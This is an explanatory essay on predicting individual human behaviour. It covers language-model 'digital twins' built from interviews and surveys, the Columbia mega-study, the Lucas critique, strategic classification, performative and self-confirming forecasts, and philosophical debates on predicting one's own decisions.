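| | Maya | Omar | Lena | Paul | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
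| Real ratings | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Same rating for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Right spread, wrong people | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Right order, all too high | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. Every model is off by 1 point on average and the scale spans 4 points, so each scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. (Strictly, the correlation is undefined when the predictions never vary, but it is convenient to count it as 0.)

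The first model matches the average rating exactly but predicts the same rating for everyone. The second also matches the spread of ratings, so its simulated survey would look perfect, but its predictions don't show who gave which rating. The third correctly ranks people by how keen they are on the job but gets everybody's rating wrong. Accuracy measures how close each prediction is to the person's actual rating, while correlation across people measures whether those who gave higher ratings got higher predictions.

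A model can also predict individuals well but the population badly. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between two parties. A model that predicts 90 of them correctly but wrongly assigns the other ten to the same party forecasts a 60–40 result. A model that predicts only 80 correctly, with ten mistakes in each direction, forecasts the result exactly. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in fast models that pick from a list of options instead of writing text. These came close to strong language models at predicting individual survey answers, but made much larger errors in estimating vote shares.

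### Twins built from interviews

In this literature, a *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about a person and told to answer as they would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 Americans. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their views on policing, and then took surveys and played games for money. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games. Each twin received the full interview transcript before each question.

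In the best-known result, the twins were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves at reproducing the participants' answers. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins picked the participant's answer 68.85% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time when asked again two weeks later, and 68.85/81.25 = 0.85.

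Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, for the same reason that researchers estimate a noise ceiling. But the ratio doesn't account for how well a model can score with little or no information about the individual. Twins that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%. In a revision of November 2026, which drops 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview, Park and colleagues also report that giving every participant the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so a model that gave everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same ratio.

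The interview still adds useful information. The transcripts state the answer to about one survey question in ten, so the model only has to retrieve it. For about four in ten, they contain evidence from which the model can infer an answer. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Much of the interview is dispensable, though, because removing 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

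Even a perfect score would cover only part of a person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the study compares recorded answers on questionnaires and tasks and does not follow anyone over time. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, says in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview does not come close to capturing a whole person.

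### The Columbia study

The hardest test so far comes from Columbia University. Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people and their digital twins (*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, 2025; published in Science Advances in 2026). The 1,784 participants (Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*) had each already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The twins, built on GPT-4.1, received all of those answers and predicted 164 outcomes, such as whether the person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

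| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |

Random answers would have had an accuracy of 0.629. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the source of the dataset behind these twins, reported a normalised score of 87%, calculated like Park's. On the new outcomes, dividing accuracy by 0.817, the same panel's consistency on an earlier set of tasks, would give the full twins a score of 92%. But a model given no information about the person would score 90%, and random answers 77%.

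The twins do less well on correlation than on accuracy, but the correlations do show that the personal data helped. (The model with no personal information probably reached a correlation of 0.080 because some studies showed different participants different versions of a question, and the model saw the same version as the person.) On one outcome, a measure of how little control people felt they had, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

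Accuracy did not rise along with correlation, for two reasons. First, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a prediction near the middle of a scale is seldom far wrong for anyone. Second, the twins shared errors, like the third model in the job example. Their average answer was off by about a third of a standard deviation, and adding personal data did not reduce this error.

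Many of the shared errors look like the language model's own tendencies. The twins were too well informed and too rational, and they trusted other people and hiring algorithms more than the people they modelled did. In one study, where participants rated ideas after learning whether a person or a twin had come up with them, people and twins each marked down the other group's ideas.

Comparing these correlations with Park's would be misleading, because Peng and colleagues calculate the correlation across people for one question at a time, while Park and colleagues calculate it across questions for one person at a time. If everybody rates holidays above dentists, a model that predicts the same two ratings for everyone will correlate perfectly with each person's ratings, even though its predictions don't distinguish one person from another.

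### Whether better data and training will close the gap

Peng and colleagues tested whether the twins' performance was limited by their data or by the language model. They trained an ordinary machine-learning program, XGBoost, on the same 500 answers, along with other participants' responses to the outcome it had to predict. It needed about 180 such participants to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. So the language model used its data fairly well, and the 500 answers apparently contain only limited information about the next one.

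Defenders of digital twins can accept this and argue that the models need better data. The best version of that argument is the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues. It gives a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, a participant's interview and survey answers, except for the answers the model has to predict.

| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
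| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Open model fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The richer data closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic twins and the participants' own consistency, and fine-tuning closed about three-quarters. Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, including the lack of variety that Peng and colleagues found. Interviews and surveys together reduced these distortions by a median of 53.5%, and fine-tuning by 69%.

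This is good evidence that twins can do better than the Columbia results on some kinds of question. However, the two studies used different questions as well as different twins. The General Social Survey questions are mostly about a person's background and settled attitudes, which other survey answers naturally help predict, while the Columbia outcomes included reactions to things participants had never seen. It is hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over until someone tests the newer twins on the Columbia outcomes. Peng and colleagues had tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Centaur, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

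The results of the economic games weaken the defenders' case. Participants divided real money, and the twins predicted how much each person would give or keep, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.27 for twins given demographic facts and 0.29 for twins given interviews and surveys, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group's average for everyone. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error, 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Personal information did not help predict what people did with real money, although it did help predict what they said about themselves.

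Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values without showing how those values turn into choices under particular incentives. They propose adding records of observed behaviour, or training models specifically on human behaviour. (Three of them have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they had designed the study and collected the data before that.)

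### Descriptions and records of behaviour

Some evidence suggests that behaviour is the better source. Binz and colleagues put a short mock interview before each transcript in Psych-201, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores where available. The interview had practically zero effect on predictions of that person's choices (Cohen's *d* between −0.02 and 0.02). The effect was no larger in developmental experiments, where children and adults are known to behave differently.

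One likely reason is that the transcript already contained the participant's earlier choices. If it shows someone turning down ten gambles, their age adds little information about their caution. A description might still help on the first few trials, before there is a record of choices, but an average over whole sessions would hardly show it. Centaur's results fit this explanation, since its lead over hand-built models in two tasks came from the participant's history.

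Chess provides much longer records. In 2022, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues further trained Maia, the network that predicts human moves, on the games of one player at a time. The tuned networks predicted their own player's moves better than the general one did. They could also help identify who had played a given set of games, which would be impossible if they had learned only how players of that strength behave.

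These networks had the advantage of predicting the same kind of behaviour they were trained on. Thousands of Anna's games are an excellent guide to her next game but probably a poor guide to how she spends money. A tuned network could also learn that she always opens with the same pawn without representing any reason for it, in which case it would be a good individual model of her play, but only a predictive one.

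### What a twin of Maya would have to get right

Suppose most people like Maya go to the café for coffee, but she goes to see her friend. A type model predicts that she will go elsewhere when the coffee machine is broken. A twin with a record of her mornings may correctly predict that she will go anyway. To count as a model of her goal, the twin should also predict how she will differ from similar people in other situations. For instance, it should predict that she will join her friend for a walk in the rain, even if her record includes no walks. A twin that had learned only that she ignores broken machines would have no basis for that prediction.

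The fairest test of a twin uses questions where the person's answer differs from the stereotype, because a stereotype does just as well on the rest. Park and colleagues tested whether a twin's answers agreed more often with the participant or with a prediction from the participant's demographics and party. Questions where the participant and the prediction agree don't affect this comparison. Twins built from a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Twins built from both interviews and surveys agreed more often with the participant, by 3.6 points. That margin is small, but it shows that a twin can match a person's answers where they differ from the stereotype.

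A twin should also respond to Maya's own reasons. If she and the twin both learn that her friend has moved to another city, the twin should predict that she will stop coming. If they learn that coffee is now half price, it should predict little change, although most people like her would come more often. Neither study tested twins in this way, and their findings about changes are not very encouraging. In Park's five experiments, even the twins with interviews and surveys typically exaggerated the effect of the experimenter's change by a factor of 4.9. In the Columbia study, twins tracked their humans less well when the wording of a question varied between participants.

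A proper test would change reasons that matter to one person but not to others like them, so researchers would have to choose the changes separately for each participant. They would also have to observe what the participant does, because asking someone how they would react if a friend moved away would produce only another survey answer.

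## Predicting people who respond to the prediction

The tests of digital twins compared predictions with what people did, and those people never learned of the predictions. Governments, banks and pollsters act on their forecasts or publish them, so people can respond.

### Why a new policy can break an old forecast

By the 1970s, economists were using large statistical models of the economy to forecast the next few months and to work out what would happen under a different policy. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, accepted that the short-term forecasts were good but argued that they were no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. A fitted relationship between income and spending, for example, reflects decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of future. If a new policy changes what they expect, people with the same goals will decide differently,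 and the old relationship will fail. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*. It applies because people have the flexibility that Kenton and colleagues treat as the mark of an agent.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and money costs the firm 14% a year. A firm that buys the machine and sells it a year later pays $114 − $85 = $29 for the year's use. A permanent 10% credit cuts the price of a new machine to $90. It also cuts the resale value by 10%, because next year's buyers can get the credit on a new machine.

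Now suppose firms know that the credit lasts a year at a time and then disappears for about five years. A firm that buys with the credit pays $90 and can still sell for $85. A firm that buys without it runs a one-in-five risk that the credit will return next year and lower the resale value.

| What firms expect | A year's use without the credit | With the credit | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
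| The credit is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| The credit comes and goes | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |

In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion to the saving, so a credit that comes and goes stimulates 4.5 times as much investment when it is switched on as a permanent credit would. The standard method treated every credit as permanent, so its estimate would have been too low by that factor. If the credit alternated yearly, the factor would be about 7. Firms in both rows of the table have the same goal and differ only in their expectations.

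Lucas made the same argument about inflation. In his model, sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell whether customers want more of their product or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. Output therefore depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected. If inflation has usually been about 2%, the data will show higher output in the years when it reached 4%. But a government that kept inflation at 4% permanently would get no extra output once people expected it.

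Economists therefore want *structural* models, which specify what people are trying to achieve, what situation they face and how they choose. An economist can change the policy in such a model and work out how people's choices would change. A *reduced-form* model relates inputs to behaviour without a theory of the behaviour. Hawkins and Armantalab point out that the same equation can be either, depending on whether it is based on such a theory.

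Structural models need more assumptions. Lucas's examples assume that people choose optimally and have *rational expectations*, meaning that the probabilities they act on are the true ones. People must also know the policy, so Lucas thought economists could hope to predict responses to a stable, well-understood rule, but not to a series of unannounced decisions. Even for the actual tax credit of 1962, he thought it might be impossible to work out what firms had expected, because the policy was so new. A later method, in *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, simulates new policies by assuming rational expectations throughout, so the accuracy of its results depends on that assumption.

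Policymakers also have goals and respond to events. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman notes that Lucas's own strategy is open to the Lucas critique and proposes also modelling how policymakers choose.

### People who adapt to being scored

A similar problem arises when a program's predictions decide what people get. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues described it as *strategic classification*. An institution announces a scoring rule, and each person then decides whether to change what the rule measures. A person whose true features are x presents the features x′ that maximise

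benefit(x′) − cost(x, x′)

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth $500 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10 to obtain by tricks that make repayment no more likely. Everyone who starts at 550 or above will find it worth reaching 600. If the bank anticipates this, it can raise the cutoff to 650, which only people who started at 600 or above will pay to reach. But reliable applicants with scores just over 600 must then spend nearly the full $500 that the loan is worth to them on tricks.

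To choose the right bar, the bank had to know what applicants wanted and how much money or effort the tricks took. Records from before it announced the rule would not show either. The bank also had to distinguish tricks from real improvement, since an applicant who pays off a debt may both raise their score and become a safer borrower.

People do adapt in this way outside the laboratory. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could receive welfare benefits. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in 2011 that scores began to bunch just on the eligible side of the cut-off after local officials got the formula. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren and colleagues rewarded people according to how they used their phones, which gave them a reason to change their habits. Scoring rules that accounted for how hard each habit was to change worked better than rules from standard machine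 learning.

Predictions can also change the outcome itself. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who becomes more likely to go bankrupt because a bank refused them a loan. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for cases where using a model changes what it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also counts gaming credit scores among these cases.

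Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) for the data that result once people respond to its use. The model θ* is *performatively stable* if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ*)

If an institution uses a stable model, collects new data and trains again, it gets the same model back. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a related measure, *performative risk*, which scores a model on the data its own use produces. A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk, and it can be bad for the people it describes.

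For example, suppose a borrower defaults with probability 10% at a low interest rate and 40% at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate whenever its forecast is above 25%. A forecast of 10% leads to the low rate and a 10% chance of default, while a forecast of 40% leads to the high rate and a 40% chance. Both forecasts are stable, and the bank's records will support whichever one it started with. A bank that started with 40% would have to offer the low rate to some borrowers with high forecasts to find out that 10% was possible.

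Field evidence that predictions change outcomes is mixed. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the standard example from finance, a formula for pricing options that became more accurate because traders used it. Schools in Wisconsin use a system that predicts which students will drop out, so that staff can help them. In 2023, Perdomo and colleagues analysed nearly a decade of data from the system and found that it ranked students' risks accurately. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

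### Forecasts that confirm themselves

Suppose Maya's café publishes a forecast of the share of its regulars who will come at eight. Many of them want a quiet table, so a forecast of p brings in a share of 0.8 − 0.5p. If the café forecasts 80%, only 40% come. If it corrects the forecast to 40%, 60% come. Each correction changes the turnout again, and this sort of regress once led people to think that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible.

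But the café can look for a forecast that produces itself:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8/1.5 = 0.53

A public forecast can be correct even if people respond to it. For example, a forecast of 53% attendance is correct if 53% of people come after hearing it. In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that such a forecast exists for elections under certain conditions, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved a more general result. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that it is enough for the outcome to stay within fixed limits and respond continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps. When the forecast is a single percentage, 0% cannot be too high and 100% cannot be too low, so if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast must be exactly right.

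The theorem does not imply that repeated correction will find this forecast. For the café's regulars, repeated correction works: the forecasts run 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and approach 53%. If the regulars reacted more strongly, with a share of 1 − 1.5p, the right forecast would be 40%, but corrections starting from 50% would run 25%, 62.5%, 6.25% and move further from it. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani complained that a philosopher who began from the regress had misunderstood their result.

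To calculate the correct forecast, the café has to know how people will react to it, including how many will believe it. If half the regulars ignored the forecast, the share would be 0.8 − 0.25p and the correct figure would be 64%. Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters may never have this information, even when a correct forecast exists. The existence result also has limits for whole economies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

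The condition that reactions be continuous can fail too. Some voters move towards whoever is leading in the polls (the *bandwagon effect*) and others towards whoever is behind (the *underdog effect*), as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues explain in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. Suppose a candidate has 55% support, but supporters who make up 10% of all voters will desert if, and only if, the published forecast is above 50%. A forecast above 50% then produces a result of 45%, and a forecast of 50% or less produces 55%, so no published forecast is right.

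A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by publishing a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if it expects many Covid cases. A forecast of many cases proves wrong because distancing then keeps cases low, and a forecast of few proves wrong because the government does nothing and cases rise. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" remains correct whatever the government does, because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

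### The paradox of predictability

A single person who always does the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast leaves no forecast that confirms itself. If a friend tells Maya that she will buy a pastry, she doesn't, and if he tells her that she won't, she does. The obvious solution is to keep the forecast secret, but Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that this may not be enough. His argument is:

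1. A predictor has some information about a person and infers from it what the person will choose.
2. The person cares more about defying the prediction than about any difference between the options.
3. The person knows what information the predictor has, and has time to work out what it implies.
4. If it implies that the person will choose A, the person works this out and chooses something else.
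5. So the information either implies something false or implies no particular choice.

Reversing the prediction doesn't help the predictor, because the person can work out the reversal too. Such contests also occur in poker and war. People usually reason about each other to only a few levels, but Scriven's argument is about what an ideal predictor could do. He thought that one could explain such choices afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted them, and he did not conclude that they have no causes.

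Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* points out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes both the predictor and the person can finish their calculations, even though each calculation includes the other. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other spends. If the person spends five hours, the predictor needs six, and if the predictor spends six, the person needs seven, so no pair of times lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, because the person never works out which prediction to defy. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess.

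Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a person it cannot predict. Scriven needed the stronger claim that there could be a person whom no predictor could predict, and his argument does not show this without the hidden premise.

Their reply does not help a predictor who announces the forecast, because the person then has nothing to calculate. Philosophers still disagree about what this means for a world governed by strict laws, where a perfect predictor should be possible. Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the existing solutions to the paradox are inadequate. A simple machine could defy announced forecasts as well as a person could, so defiance does not depend on any special human freedom.

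### Predicting one's own decision

Maya also makes predictions about herself. Some philosophers think she can't sensibly assign probabilities to her own options while she is choosing between them, even though her friends can.

Wolfgang Spohn's argument starts from the idea that the bets a person will accept reveal their probabilities. If Maya thinks rain is 70% likely, she will pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and up to $70 for one that pays $100. Now suppose she is choosing between coffee and tea, and coffee is worth $1 more to her. She will pay anything under $9 for a ticket that pays $10 if she has tea, and anything under $99 for one that pays $100, and then have tea. Her choice depends only on whether she gains more than the dollar she gives up, so the bets she accepts don't reveal a probability of having tea. Spohn adds that she doesn't need one, because she can choose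 the drink she likes better.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) adds a step to the argument. Maya would pay almost the full prize for a ticket on coffee, because she can make sure that it wins. If her bets show her probabilities, she must already be certain that she will have coffee. Tea is no longer a serious possibility for her, so she has nothing left to decide. Levi claims only that assigning probabilities to one's own options would be useless for deciding, not that it is contradictory.

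In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link with betting because a bet can change the thing being bet on. Someone confident of falling asleep tonight would be less confident after betting a million dollars on it. He also points out that Maya has plenty of evidence about what she will choose, including what she has ordered before and any slight inclination she feels now. Being certain that she won't drink petrol doesn't mean she is unable to.

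Hájek's most awkward case for Levi and Spohn involves a person's beliefs about things other than their own choice. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

These objections seem decisive against a complete ban. Such probabilities can also be useful. If Maya thinks the other regulars reason much as she does, how likely she is to choose the café is evidence about how crowded it will be, though she still has to make the choice herself.

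Hieronymi (2026) explains this in *Prediction and Decision* by saying that prediction and decision answer different questions. You answer "Will I lose this match?" with evidence, such as how good the opponent is, and "Shall I lose this match?" with reasons in favour of losing. You can be sure of the answer to the first kind of question without having settled the second. Suppose a friend who knows you well says that you will decide to adopt a child, and you believe them. You still have to weigh the reasons and decide, and your confidence in your friend need not stop you from doing so.

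A prediction about oneself can also be a good reason to act. A professor who always procrastinates should probably decline to write a review rather than accept and let everyone down. White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), accepts such uses but argues for a limit on them. In one of his cases, which Hieronymi discusses, Pierre expects to let slip a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress people. He is using his own weakness as an excuse. If he told it now because letting it slip later would do much more damage, his reasoning could be acceptable.

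### Forecasting people and treating them as agents

Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people normally settle what they will do by making up their minds, not by studying themselves. Someone who could answer "will I keep my promise?" only by looking at their past behaviour would be treating their own will as if it were someone else's.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson drew a related contrast between two ways of treating other people. In the *participant attitude*, we argue with people, rely on their word, and feel grateful or resentful. In the *objective attitude*, we see a person as something to manage, treat or work around. Strawson thought we can take the objective attitude towards anyone for a while, but could not live with other people if we took it all the time.

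Hieronymi objects to the idea that prediction and decision belong to separate points of view. We constantly predict what our friends will do, and relying on someone's promise involves expecting them to keep it. A forecast becomes objectionable when it replaces the other person's decision. If Maya is considering a job in another city, her friend may be 95% sure that she will take it. Even if he is right, it would be wrong for him to accept the job on her behalf.

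### Which limits a model of goals can remove

The Lucas critique and the gaming of scores are mainly problems for predictors that lack a model of goals. Such a predictor can partly overcome them if its training data include many policy changes, because it can then learn how behaviour shifts with the rules. It will still predict poorly under a policy unlike any in the data. A model of what people want can be used to predict how they would respond to such a policy, provided that it also correctly represents what they know, expect and can do.

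A model of people's goals also helps a forecaster find a self-confirming forecast, by predicting how people will react to each figure. If their reactions change abruptly from one figure to the next, there may be no self-confirming forecast, however good the model is. No predictor can correctly tell a determined contrarian whether they will say yes or no. Keeping the forecast private may solve that problem, as long as the contrarian can't work it out independently. The first-person limit doesn't restrict outside predictors, since Maya would still have to make her decision even if someone else had forecast it perfectly.

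A friend who understands Maya's contrary mood still can't correctly tell her whether she will buy a pastry. But he can predict how she will respond to a forecast, so if he wants her to skip the pastry, he can tell her that she is sure to buy one.
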